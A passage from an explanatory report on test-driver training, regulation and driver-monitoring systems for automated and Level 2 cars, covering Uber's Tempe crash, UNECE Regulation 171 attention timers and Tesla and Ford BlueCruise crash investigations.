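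More unusually, the company also uses interviews and questionnaires to check mindset. It looks for people who are interested in new technology but "not naively confident" in it, and who will keep expecting failure after a long run of success. The consortium reasons that test drivers must stay vigilant for longer as the technology improves and errors become rarer. But anyone can claim in an interview to expect failure, and the practice names no questionnaire that predicts who will still expect it after 72 uneventful laps.

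Training begins without any automation. Trainees learn traffic law in a classroom, then practise stopping, swerving and regaining control on a closed course. They also learn to notice when their attention is slipping. Next they drive manually in and around the area where the ADS will operate. They must pass a written exam and a driving test before continuing their training.

Trainees then study the strengths and weaknesses of each sensor, what the ADS cannot handle, and how to tell whether it is engaged. They return to the closed course, where actors perform scripted moves. The instructors already know how the ADS will respond to each move, so trainees learn what its normal behaviour looks like.

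Fault injection comes next. Instructors deliberately make the system fail, either by setting up situations beyond its abilities or by running it in a degraded state, and the trainee has to take over. The consortium says companies should never do this on public roads and suggests simulators for the most dangerous cases.

Fault injection lets a trainee experience more failures in a day than a good ADS might produce in months. It also gives immediate feedback, which Mackworth found slowed the decline in his volunteers' detection. But trainees on a closed course know that something is about to go wrong, so they practice takeovers rather than staying alert through the weeks before one is needed.

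Trainees then take another written test and closed-course assessment. After that, they go out on public roads under supervision, sometimes starting in the passenger seat, and experienced staff check their skills on progressively harder routes.

Training continues after the first shift. At least once a day, managers brief the crew on software changes and known limitations. Drivers periodically take tests on the current version of the system and return to the closed course to practise skills they rarely use, including responding to deliberately introduced faults. A driver who breaks a rule or has been away for a long time may have to repeat some or all of their training.

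SAE International has since incorporated much of the consortium's content into the December 2020 edition of its own road-testing guidance, *J3018 202012* (2020). That edition also raised the document from an information report to a recommended practice, and it calls for companies to pair novices with experienced testers. Retailers still sell it as the current edition, and SAE's catalogue page for the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's practice still lists that practice under its November 2019 number.

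### Crews, breaks and hours

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium recommends having at least two people in the car during early testing. The driver can concentrate on safety while a co-driver watches the system and takes notes, and either may speak up about a danger. The consortium takes its definition of "early" from an American defence handbook, where it means demonstrating a prototype in an operational environment. That could describe most road testing, so a company has considerable discretion over when to stop using a second person.

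Limiting the advice to early testing is also hard to reconcile with the consortium's reasoning. If staying vigilant gets harder as failures become rarer, a second lookout may be more useful in later testing.

The consortium gives a baseline break of 15 minutes after every two hours of automated driving, which companies should adjust to the difficulty of the roads and the maturity of the system. It sets no maximum shift length. It acknowledges that there is no definitive research on the question and points to American limits for other jobs, from eight or nine hours of flying for pilots to 12 hours for railway staff.

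Limits on lorry drivers' hours are a poor guide to how long a supervisor should work, because a lorry driver who is allowed 11 hours spends them driving rather than monitoring. In Mackworth's experiment, most of the decline in detection came within the first hour, well before the first break on a two-hour schedule.

### Uber's course, before and after

Uber accepted applicants who were at least 21, had one to three years' driving experience depending on age, and had no more than three minor violations in the previous three years. Rafaela Vasquez had two speeding citations in the two years before she joined, so she qualified. She might also have passed the consortium's check, which rejects applicants only for serious offences.

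Her training lasted three weeks. According to the NTSB, the first week of Uber's course covered company policy and handling the car. In the second, trainees drove on a closed track where motorised dummies stepped into the road, sometimes away from crosswalks, and learned to scan for pedestrians who might do the same. They also learned the limits of the ADS and took a written test and a driving test. In the third week, they supervised the ADS on public roads beside a mentor, who decided whether they were ready.

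So Uber had trained Vasquez for almost exactly the hazard she later missed. The NTSB concluded that her driving experience and her knowledge of the ADS were not factors in the crash. Uber had never reprimanded her and gave her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

The weakness was more in how Uber enforced its rules. Uber was supposed to dismiss drivers who used a phone at the wheel, but of the 18 it caught, it dismissed nine and retrained nine. The phone policy was part of a general booklet, and drivers did not sign the policy separately. Uber's policy was also to test recruits for drugs, but it never tested Vasquez.

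The new course still lasted at least three weeks, with 30 hours of instruction and evaluation before a driver could operate a test car. It added material on fatigue, distraction and communication between the two crew members. Drivers now had to acknowledge the phone policy individually and recertify every year.

Uber also cut the maximum time a driver could spend at the wheel from ten hours to four hours per shift, and required a break after two hours instead of four and a half. The new limits are easier to defend, but they would have made no difference on the night of the crash, because Vasquez had been driving for only about 45 minutes and the NTSB found no evidence that she was tired.

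### What training can and cannot fix

Training can teach a person where the sensors are weak, which junctions cause trouble, and how to take over. It has much less effect on whether the person is looking when something happens, or acts on what they see.

In the Swedish experiments, 16 of the 60 trained drivers (27 percent) crashed, compared with 5 of the 16 (31 percent) who had only read a manual. These figures come from separate experiments with small groups, so training could have a useful effect that they don't show, though a large effect is unlikely.

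The type of training probably matters. The company had told one test driver in Chu and colleagues' interviews that the radar often missed low objects, but the driver found this hard to act on when an obstacle suddenly appeared, and learned it better from being startled by one. Many interviewees said that classroom theory had done little to improve their judgment in emergencies and that they had learned the car's limits by trial and error on public roads. This supports more use of fault injection, where trainees can make the same mistakes without endangering anyone.

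No published study seems to have compared the share of machine errors that drivers miss after different kinds of training. Until one does, a company can show that its drivers passed the course, but not how many fewer errors they will miss because of it.

### How test drivers describe the job

The Chinese drivers came mostly from other driving jobs, such as taxi and ride-hailing work, and had driven professionally for an average of 6.8 years. Their training lasted from a few weeks to several months. One driver said that about half of his group had failed the exams.

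Twenty-four of the 26 drivers told Chu and colleagues that supervising took more attention than driving, and few said that their attention faded. This is consistent with experiments, since they worked on busy city streets and typically drove for no more than an hour at a time. But Chu and colleagues acknowledge that the drivers also had reason to hide lapses, because they could lose their jobs for admitting to one.

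Some employers made the work harder by asking drivers to hold back. One driver's company wanted him to take over less quickly, because an early takeover would hide the mistake the car was about to make. Other employers told drivers to step in at the first doubt. In an emergency the drivers ignored such guidance, and 21 of them preferred to take control in risky situations even if the car might be right. That is a good bias for a supervisor, because a needless takeover usually does little harm.

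Updates also caused trouble because engineers often gave drivers only a rough idea of how a new version would behave, and the drivers had to learn the rest in traffic. One driver nearly hit an obstacle after a remote engineer told him that a fault had been fixed. The consortium's pre-trip briefings are meant to prevent this, but they can cover only the faults that engineers know about.

Chinese law also held the drivers responsible for traffic violations, even those caused by the ADS alone. Employers might pay compensation, but they could not restore the points on a driver's licence. One man said that if he took over just before a crash, the company might say he had contributed to it, but if he did not take over, he had failed in his duty. Two-thirds of the drivers considered their company's way of assigning responsibility unfair.

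Several drivers expected automation to eliminate their jobs and saw no future in the work. This is a safety problem as well as a personal one. One driver said it had taken about a year to get to know the car, so a company that offers no prospects may lose drivers just as they become good at predicting the car's mistakes.

The six bus drivers in *Experiences of the Safety Operator Role in the MultiCAV Project* (Flower, Calvert and Parkhurst, 2024) were much happier. In 2023 they supervised an automated minibus in Oxfordshire, first around a business park at up to 20 mph, then to Didcot's railway station on a route with a 40 mph section. All had driven buses for at least four years, and the company had picked them partly for their accident and complaint records.

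Their preparation took less than two days, with two or three hours on a track, a morning in a classroom and four hours on the route. The six shared the driving time, so each had roughly an hour at the wheel if they split it equally. According to Flower and colleagues, the training seems to have followed the consortium's guidance. That judgment is generous, because the guidance calls for written and practical tests, and the trainer said there had been no formal tests.

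| | Training | Assessment | Time at the wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's advice | No set length | Written and practical tests at several stages | 15-minute break every two hours, as a baseline |
| Uber before the crash | At least three weeks | Written and driving tests, then a mentor's approval | Up to ten hours, with a break after 4.5 |
| Uber after the crash | At least three weeks | Written and driving tests, repeated certification | Up to four hours a shift, with a break after two |
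| Chinese companies | Weeks to months | Several rounds of exams | Typically up to an hour at a time |
| Oxfordshire buses | Under two days | Two laps of the route under observation | Mostly two-hour stints |

The buses ran for 12 weeks without a safety incident or near miss, and the drivers said they were never bored and had no trouble concentrating. Most thought they could work longer stints. But the evidence consists entirely of interviews. Nobody measured the drivers' attention or reaction times, and all six were keen to stay on the project.

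When discussing trust, the supervisors said they were nervous at first and took over "for every small reason". Three of them still reported two to four takeovers per 12-minute circuit on the first route, or one every three to six minutes. Taking over that often would help keep any supervisor alert.

As the bus improved and the supervisors got used to it, they intervened less. One said that when the bus mounted the kerb at a roundabout, he waited because it usually corrected itself. He was a professional with weeks of experience on the vehicle, but he reasoned in the same way as the Volvo drivers who expected their car to steer round the bag.

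Flower and colleagues point out that a driver who trusts the system too little at selection may later trust it too much, so an interview about mindset cannot permanently settle whether a driver's trust is appropriate. Most of the six drivers came to feel that they no longer needed a colleague on board, and the bus company gave them the option of working alone. A driver's confidence is a bad reason to remove the second person, because confidence tends to grow as staying vigilant gets harder.

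### What the law requires of test drivers

California has regulated who may work as a test driver since 2014. The version of the California Code of Regulations in force before 2026 required the manufacturer to certify to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that each test driver met certain requirements. These included three years with a licence, no more than one point for traffic violations in that time, and ten years without a drink-driving conviction. Vasquez's two speeding citations would probably have disqualified her, but only by luck, since a speeding record is a poor guide to how well someone watches a machine.

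California approved new rules on 28 April 2026. The California DMV calls them the most comprehensive in the country in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The rules, *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, define a test driver as a person in the driver's seat who has the right class of licence, monitors the road, supervises the ADS and can take over immediately. A company needs a permit to test with such a driver.

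The rules also define a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the ADS does not pose an unreasonable risk. Most of its elements apply even when a test driver is on board, including an account of how the company finds and manages safety risks. The NTSB had criticised Uber for lacking such a process.

Companies must test with a driver, then without one, before they can deploy commercially, according to Inside Global Tech, a legal commentary site. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) gives the minimum distance for each testing phase as 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. Completing 50,000 miles without a police-reported accident proves little by itself, because an ordinary driver would do so about nine times in ten at Templeton's estimate of one such accident per 500,000 miles.

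Britain relies more on guidance. The government's *Code of Practice: Automated Vehicle Trialling*, rewritten in 2019 and updated since, calls for every trial to have a driver or operator, inside or outside the vehicle, who is ready, able and willing to resume control. That person needs the right category of licence, and the code strongly recommends several years' experience with that type of vehicle. Organisations should also train them on the system under test and manage their fatigue.

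The code is not law, but ignoring it could count against a company after a crash. *Safety Operators in Automated Vehicle Testing and Trialling* (2021), a British Standards Institution guide also known as PAS 1884, covers the details of selection and training for British companies.

### What owners get instead

None of these protections covers the owner of a Level 2 car. SAE International excludes Levels 1 and 2 from its road-testing guidance, the consortium does the same, and California's testing rules begin at Level 3. An owner needs only an ordinary driving licence, and usually gets a manual, some notices on the screen and perhaps a few minutes with a salesperson. California requires sellers of new cars to give buyers a notice describing what a partial automation feature can and cannot do, but someone who borrows the car may never see it.

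Owners learn from use, but slowly and incompletely. In *Longer-Term Exposure vs Training* (2022), Carney, Gaspar and Horrey followed new owners through their first six months with adaptive cruise control and compared them with people who had received thorough training. The owners' understanding improved, but most did not reach the trained group's level, and some held dangerous misconceptions, such as that the system would react to stationary objects. A driver can believe this for months without harm if they never come up behind stationary traffic with the system on.

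Brief instruction helps drivers understand a driver assistance display, but only partly. In *Effects of Training and Display Content on Level 2 Driving Automation Interface Usability* (2020), Mueller and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety showed 80 people videos filmed from the driver's seat of a Mercedes with a Level 2 system. Half had first heard a short explanation of the dashboard icons. They understood the display better than the others, but often still could not say why lane centring had temporarily stopped. An owner who does not know why it stopped cannot anticipate when it will stop again.

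Both studies measured understanding, not whether it helps owners catch more errors, and the Swedish results are a reason to be cautious about assuming that it does. Training could still be worthwhile if it persuaded owners not to use a system where it works badly, such as in a street full of parked vans, because they would then have no system errors to catch there.

### What a name suggests

A product's name is the only instruction that every owner receives. For *What's in a Name?* (2020), Eric Teoh, also of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, asked more than 2,000 drivers about five Level 2 systems, telling them only each system's name. Forty-eight percent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", compared with 33 percent or less for each of the other four systems.

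In *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020), a study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, Singer and Jenness had 90 people try the same system under one of two invented names. The "AutonoDrive" group got a briefing that emphasized the system's abilities, and the "DriveAssist" group got one that emphasized its limits. The AutonoDrive group overestimated the system more. Because the groups received different briefings as well as different names, the study can't separate the effect of the name from that of the briefing.

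A system's name does not fully explain why drivers treat it as self-driving. In 2022, Mueller and colleagues published a survey of about 600 regular users, in which 53 percent of those with Cadillac's Super Cruise were comfortable treating their car as self-driving, compared with 42 percent for Tesla's Autopilot and 12 percent for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. The name "Super Cruise" suggests less automation than "Autopilot" does, but the system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. Owners may learn more from what the car lets them do every day than from the system's name.

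California prohibits names and marketing that would lead a reasonable person to think a Level 2 car is autonomous. Tesla added "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving" in 2024. In December 2025 the DMV found Tesla's use of "Autopilot" misleading, and Tesla then dropped the term from its marketing in the state. These changes cost little and probably correct some false beliefs among buyers. There is no good evidence on how much they change an owner's behavior after six months with the car.

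### Whether owners are doing test drivers' work

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars since the 1990s, objects to the division between owners and test drivers. He criticizes Tesla's release of FSD to customers, which began in 2020 under the label "beta". Tesla warned early users in its notes that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time".

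Koopman argues that the person behind the wheel is doing a test driver's work, whatever the programme is called. The software is unfinished, and its maker is still finding dangerous errors in it. The driver must catch those errors on public roads, and recordings of the drives help the company write the next version. Pedestrians and other drivers face the same danger whether the person at the wheel is an employee or a customer, and they have not agreed to it in either case. In *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation and Trust* (2022), written with the lawyer William Widen, he holds that such a programme should therefore meet the road-testing standard J3018, including its provisions for trained drivers and oversight.

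Tesla argues that FSD is a Level 2 product and that improvements to it do not change this. In letters to the California DMV in late 2020, the company said that the feature needed constant supervision and that it expected the final release to remain at Level 2. In Tesla's view, the testing rules therefore did not apply. Tesla says drivers are responsible, and the car repeatedly reminds them of this. The company has also added a cabin camera to check their attention.

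From 2021 Tesla selected users for its FSD beta on the basis of a "safety score", which the car calculated from factors such as hard braking and following too closely. The score mostly measured driving, which is a different skill from supervising. In November 2022 Tesla opened the beta to every North American customer who had paid for FSD.

Tesla has a good case under the wording of the taxonomy. Since the level depends on the manufacturer's intention, a supervised product can stay at Level 2 even if the company develops a driverless one from the same code. But Koopman's argument is about risk, not classification. An owner needs the same vigilance as an employee to catch a car setting off through a red light, and making the owner legally responsible does not provide that vigilance.

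His remedy is harder to apply than his diagnosis, because nobody is going to put millions of car owners through a three-week course or seat a colleague beside each of them. Owners also choose their trips, mostly drive for less than two hours, and have their own safety at stake.

However, carmakers could adopt some of the safeguards used for test drivers at little cost. They could require a short course with simulated failures and a test before the system will switch on. A carmaker that considers its customers capable of supervising the system should have little objection to testing them. Carmakers could also explain in plain language what each update changes and make drivers take breaks on long trips.

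California's new rules leave some room for Koopman's view. The DMV counts a vehicle as autonomous if its maker designed it "with the goal" of reaching Level 3 or above, even if a person on board monitors it. The department may use demonstrations, other agencies' reports and press coverage to decide whether a car qualifies. If a manufacturer tells regulators that its system will always need a driver but tells customers that the same cars will soon drive themselves, the department may use the second statement as evidence.

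## Monitoring whether the person is watching

Carmakers cannot supervise their customers as an employer supervises test drivers, but they can equip cars with driver monitoring systems. These use sensors and software to estimate whether the driver is attentive, and they warn or act when the driver is not. The sensors cannot measure attention directly, so the software infers it from things that usually go with it, such as a hand on the wheel or eyes on the road.

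### What the sensors measure

The cheapest method uses a sensor that cars with power steering already have, which measures torque, or how hard the driver is twisting the wheel. A hand resting on the rim usually adds a slight pull, which the software treats as a sign that someone is holding the wheel. A driver who is watching the road carefully but has a light, even grip may produce too little torque and get a warning. Some cars instead have a touch sensor in the rim, which detects a hand without any pull. Neither sensor detects where the driver is looking.

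A cabin camera comes closer. It usually sits on the steering column or near the mirror, with infrared lamps so that it works in the dark. Software finds the face in each image and uses the arrangement of eyes, nose and mouth to estimate which way the head is pointing. It estimates gaze from the position of the pupils, often relative to the lamps' reflection in the eye. It also measures how far the eyelids have closed, from which it can calculate a common index of drowsiness known as PERCLOS:

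PERCLOS = time with the eyes at least 80 percent closed ÷ length of the period

Someone whose eyes were closed for nine of the last 60 seconds scores 15 percent. Ordinary blinking accounts for about 5 percent or less.

Head direction is easier to measure than gaze but less informative. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement* (2024), a draft test protocol from the European organisation that publishes crash-test ratings, uses "owl type movement" for looking away mainly by turning the head. Engineers call moving only the eyes "lizard" movement. A system that tracks only the head will miss a driver who reads a phone in his lap by moving only his eyes. Gaze tracking can detect this, but sunglasses, low sun or a drooping eyelid may make it fail.

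People can also deceive some monitors on purpose, and torque sensors are the more vulnerable kind because they respond to force from any source.

### From a glance to a stop

A typical program uses each camera image to assign the driver's gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, a mirror or the lap. When the gaze leaves the zones that matter for driving, a timer starts. If the timer reaches its limit, the car warns the driver, then warns more insistently, and finally slows down. A driver who lets this happen repeatedly temporarily loses use of the system.

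*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets maximum times for each step in Level 2 systems, which it calls driver control assistance systems. UNECE's vehicle rules apply in most of Europe and in several countries elsewhere. The table shows these times for a driver who looks away at 130 km/h and never looks back at the road.

| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must do by then | Distance travelled |
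|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Ask the driver to look at the road | 181 m |
| 8 s | Repeat the request more strongly, with sound or vibration | 289 m |
| 13 s | Tell the driver to take control at once | 469 m |
| 18 s | Begin bringing itself to a stop | 650 m |

A manufacturer may skip steps or act sooner. The time limit for hands is more lenient. The car must warn the driver after five seconds without a hand on the wheel, or after ten if it can confirm that the driver's eyes are on the road.

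The program also needs a rule for when to reset the timer. Under Regulation 171, a look at the road must last long enough for the situation, and at least 200 milliseconds. Suppose a driver repeatedly reads a phone for 4.5 seconds and then looks up for 0.3 seconds. A simple five-second timer that reset after a 200-millisecond look at the road would never warn him, though he would be watching the road only 6 percent of the time. UNECE tells manufacturers to deal with repeated short looks away but lets them choose the method.

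Losing the system deters drivers more than a chime does. The original regulation required a lockout for the rest of the trip only after the car had begun more than one such stop. Under the stricter amendment adopted in 2025, one stop, two orders to take control or three escalated warnings within half an hour disable the system for at least 30 minutes, and the car then prompts the driver to read the instructions.

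### How long the timer should run

A short timer annoys attentive drivers, who have good reasons to check a mirror or the speed. A long one lets the car travel a long way while nobody is looking. As an invented example, suppose an attentive driver looks away from the road 400 times an hour for 0.8 seconds on average, and that the share of those glances lasting longer than T seconds is

share = e^(−T ÷ 0.8)

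The last column adds the distance the car covers while the driver takes 1.5 seconds to respond to the warning and then brakes at 7 m/s², as in the earlier examples.

| Timer | Warnings an hour for an attentive driver | Distance unseen at 130 km/h | Total distance to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 33 | 72 m | 220 m |
| 3.5 s | 5 | 126 m | 274 m |
| 5 s | Fewer than 1 | 181 m | 328 m |

If a stationary queue comes into view 300 metres ahead just as the driver looks down, a 3.5-second timer warns him in time to stop, but a five-second timer does not. The shorter timer produces about four more warnings an hour. Reducing it further to two seconds adds another 28 warnings an hour and alerts him only 54 metres sooner. Real glances will not follow this curve exactly, but any realistic curve has the same general shape, because short glances away are far more common than long ones.

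None of these limits matches the point at which looking away becomes dangerous. In the best-known study of drivers filmed in ordinary traffic, which followed 100 cars and was published in 2006, glances away of more than two seconds roughly doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. A warning at five seconds therefore comes well after the danger has begun, and although it can end an unusually long lapse, it does little about the shorter lapses that are more common.

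The Tempe crash shows that a difference of a second or two in the timer's length can matter. Vasquez last looked down about six seconds before impact. A 3.5-second timer would have sounded about 2.5 seconds before impact, while a five-second timer would have sounded only when she was already looking up. Either timer would probably also have sounded much earlier in the trip, because some of her previous looks down were long.

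The amended UN regulation shortens the timer as speed rises, but only for drivers with their hands off the wheel. The limit is five seconds up to 60 km/h, then falls linearly to 3.5 seconds at 130 km/h. Even with the shorter limit, a car at 130 km/h travels 126 metres while the driver looks away, compared with 83 metres at 60 km/h.

Tesla has moved towards a different kind of variable timer. In December 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the newest version of FSD would let drivers text, depending on the surrounding traffic. Letting drivers look away for longer on an empty road reduces nuisance warnings, but the car detects whether the road is empty with the same cameras and software whose errors the driver is supposed to catch. If the software fails to detect a pedestrian, it will also set the timer as if the road were empty.

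### Which limits are binding

Two of the five main schemes were legally binding on new cars somewhere in the world by October 2026. Two others are ratings, which a manufacturer can ignore if it accepts some damage to its reputation.

| Scheme | Time limits | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171 | Eyes off the road: 5 s, or down to 3.5 s at motorway speed with hands off | Binding for approval of systems under it |
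| EU distraction warning | Looking down: 3.5 s from 50 km/h, 6 s from 20 km/h | Binding on new cars in the EU |
| Euro NCAP | About 3 s for one look away, or 10 s in total within 30 s, in the protocol used from 2023 | Voluntary rating, revised for 2026 |
| IIHS safeguard ratings | Two kinds of alert within 15 s, slowing by 35 s | Voluntary rating |
| China's Level 2 standard | Close to the UN limits in the September 2025 draft | Mandatory once it takes effect |

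The UN limits are a large improvement on the older Regulation 79. *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaigning group in Brussels, explains that the older regulation required a system to check only whether the driver was holding the wheel. After the driver let go, the system could wait 15 seconds before giving its first warning and 30 seconds before giving an audible one, then keep steering for another 30 seconds. At 130 km/h, a car travels more than two kilometres in that minute.

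The EU rule applies to ordinary driving, even without automation. According to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023), the requirement started on 7 July 2024. It covered new models first and all new cars two years later. The rule concentrates on the eyes because the Commission found in 2015 that distractions that draw a driver's gaze away appear to be the most dangerous kind.

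Under the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023), the timer runs only while the driver looks into a zone roughly more than 30 degrees below eye level and away from the windows. This zone includes a phone on the driver's knee, the gear lever and usually the touchscreen, but not a passenger's face or a phone held up in front of the windscreen. The driver can switch the warnings off, but they come back the next time the car starts.

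The approval test is also easy. It can use a single person in the driver's seat, without glasses, a hat, a mask or any facial hair except eyebrows, unless the manufacturer allows them. In harder conditions, the European Commission lets the manufacturer add 1.5 seconds to either limit. A car can therefore pass the test and still perform poorly when the driver has a beard and sunglasses.

Under the EU and UN rules, switching on a Level 2 system can lengthen the time a driver may look at a phone in his lap before he gets a warning. Under the EU rule, someone driving unaided at 100 km/h gets a warning after looking down for 3.5 seconds. If he switches on a Level 2 system and keeps his hands on the wheel, the manufacturer may turn off that warning and rely on the system's own monitor, which the UN rule allows to wait five seconds. The UN rule is not simply weaker, because it covers more directions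 of gaze.

A UN version of the distraction rule is set to apply in other countries. *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems*, from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, records a vote of 35 to none in favour. Regulators expected the new rules from the session where the vote was held to take effect in October 2026.

Ratings can be stricter than the law because carmakers don't have to meet them. Euro NCAP's cumulative limit of ten seconds looking away in 30 would catch a driver who keeps looking back at the road for only a third of a second. Its 2026 draft also covers drivers who are impaired, asleep or unresponsive, and describes a "high sensitivity mode" in which the car's crash-avoidance systems warn or brake earlier to make up for the driver's state. This is a sensible use of monitoring, because the reason to delay AEB is that the driver is probably about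 to react, which isn't true of a driver whose eyes are closed.

The IIHS ratings cover the whole set of safeguards around a Level 2 system, including what happens when a driver ignores every alert. In its first results, published in March 2024, the institute rated 11 of 14 systems poor, two marginal, one acceptable and none good. The United States has no federal rule requiring driver monitoring for Level 2, so these ratings are the closest thing American buyers have to a standard.

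China's industry ministry published its draft in September 2025 and planned to apply it to new models from 2027. In January 2026, China's delegate told a UN working group that the country was still developing the standard and watching Regulation 171 closely, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026). He also asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions of the regulation were safe enough, and Norway's delegate asked a similar question. The chair of the drafting group did not answer them, replying instead that each revision added new uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies.

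The regulation has loosened as well as tightened. Amendments that became binding on 26 September 2025 let drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways, provided that the camera confirms they are looking ahead (United Nations, 2025). According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026), regulators adopted further amendments in June 2026 that allow the car to start manoeuvres on its own in more places, including ordinary roads. Norway welcomed the better monitoring but warned that the extra freedom might bring Level 2 too close to an automated driving system.

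Better monitoring has thus become the justification for relaxing the requirement that drivers keep their hands on the wheel. UNECE already relied heavily on the driver. Its regulation acknowledges that a system may not be able to obey every country's traffic rules, and states that the driver's continued involvement "is deemed to compensate for this". That compensation is missing if the monitor wrongly classes a driver as involved.

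### Hands without eyes: Williston and Culver City

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove under a lorry's trailer that was crossing its path, killing the Tesla's driver. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip, during which the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The car showed him several visual warnings, most followed by an audible one, and each time he touched the wheel and then let go.

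In its 2017 report on the crash, the NTSB found that either driver could have seen the other in time to act. It gave the probable cause as the lorry driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's inattention, and criticised a design that let him disengage from driving for so long. It called steering torque a poor way to measure engagement, since a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road, and asked carmakers to find a better one.

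The second crash followed the same pattern, but no one was hurt. On 22 January 2018, on a motorway in Culver City, California, the vehicle in front of a Model S changed lanes and revealed a parked fire engine. The Tesla, on Autopilot, sped up and hit it at about 31 mph. The car had detected torque from the driver's hands for 51 seconds of the 13 minutes and 48 seconds before the crash. This time the NTSB named Autopilot's design as part of the probable cause.

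Both drivers were within the limits the manufacturer had set. A monitor that allows a minute or more between touches of the wheel shows little more than that the driver can respond to a chime. Some drivers on the Swedish test track hit an obstacle with their hands on the wheel, which suggests that requiring hands on the wheel throughout would not have been enough.

### A recall, and a review of the recall

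NHTSA opened an investigation of Autopilot in August 2021 after a series of crashes into parked emergency vehicles. The agency examined 956 crashes and had enough information to classify 467 of them. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, and for at least ten in 19 of those. The agency also counted 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of the system apparently played a part.

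In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States, nearly all it had sold there with Autopilot. It did not accept NHTSA's analysis but agreed to send out new software. The update made the warnings more prominent, added checks when a driver switched on Autopilot away from motorways, and suspended Autopilot use for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened another into whether the recall had worked. By that May, it had counted 20 crashes involving cars that had received the update. It also objected that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Twenty crashes in such a large fleet do not show that the update failed, because NHTSA did not say how many there would have been without it. The objection to an optional safeguard is stronger, since the drivers who most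 need one are the most likely to turn it off.

The remedy was also limited by hardware. Software can shorten the interval between warnings, but many of the older cars in the recall had no cabin camera, and a torque sensor can't detect where someone is looking.

A study that IIHS researchers published in September 2024 showed how drivers adapt to such warnings. Fourteen people new to Autopilot drove more than 12,000 miles with it and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. Over the weeks, they spent more time on other activities and got quicker at responding before a warning escalated. They had learned from the warnings how to do what the monitor required, as drivers do to some extent with any warning. A driver who looks up at every chime is better off than one who never looks up, but a drop in escalated warnings is poor evidence that drivers are paying more attention.

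### Cameras on the eyes: Ford BlueCruise

Ford's BlueCruise is a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved motorways while an infrared camera tracks their head and eyes. The NTSB had asked for better driver monitoring after the Williston crash, and BlueCruise is a test of it. In early 2024, Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stationary cars at night in two separate crashes. The first, in San Antonio, Texas, on 24 February, killed one person, and the second, in Philadelphia on 3 March, killed two. The NTSB opened investigations into both.

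Prosecutors in Pennsylvania charged the Philadelphia driver with homicide while driving under the influence. A drunk driver may pass a camera check for whether the eyes are open and pointing forward. Detecting impairment is a separate task, which is one reason Euro NCAP has added it.

NHTSA began its own inquiry and in January 2025 upgraded it to an engineering analysis covering about 129,000 cars. The agency concentrated on BlueCruise itself because, like many other Level 2 systems, it has trouble with stationary vehicles when travelling at high speed. The driver therefore has to notice a stationary vehicle from far away, at night, after many miles in which the car has handled everything else.

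Two crashes are far too few to compare BlueCruise with systems that monitor steering torque, but they show that such crashes can happen even with a gaze camera. IIHS also rated BlueCruise's safeguards poor in the same spring.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A civil jury had to decide who should pay for a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction at about 60 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and severely injured her companion, Dillon Angulo.

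McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control, and Tesla argued that no car of that time could have prevented the crash. Lawyers for Angulo and the Benavides family did not dispute that McGee was at fault, but argued that Tesla shared the blame because it had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, had monitored them poorly, and had encouraged them to expect too much of the system.

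On 1 August 2025 the federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible. It set compensation at 129 million dollars, of which Tesla's share was about 43 million, and added 200 million in punitive damages against the company alone. Tesla said it would appeal and asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Bloom refused both requests in February 2026.

The jury assigned the manufacturer less blame than Marc Green would assign the company in Tempe, but much more than the prosecution of Vasquez did. This is only one jury's view of a 2019 car that monitored steering torque. Still, the verdict weakens the assumption that a warning in the manual transfers all responsibility to the driver. Carmakers that can fit a better monitor now have a financial reason to do so.

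### What gaze cannot show

A driver can look at a hazard while thinking about something else. UNECE acknowledges that current monitoring cannot directly assess this "cognitive disengagement". ETSC argues more forcefully in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026) that eyes on the road do not guarantee that the driver is ready to act. A camera also cannot detect that an alert driver has seen the obstacle and is waiting for the car to brake, as some drivers on the Swedish track were.

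A simple sum shows how much this limits monitoring. Suppose a supervisor's eyes are off the road for 10 percent of the machine's errors, and that she misses 90 percent of those errors. When her eyes are on the road, she misses 12 percent. Then

share missed = 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.12 ≈ 20 percent

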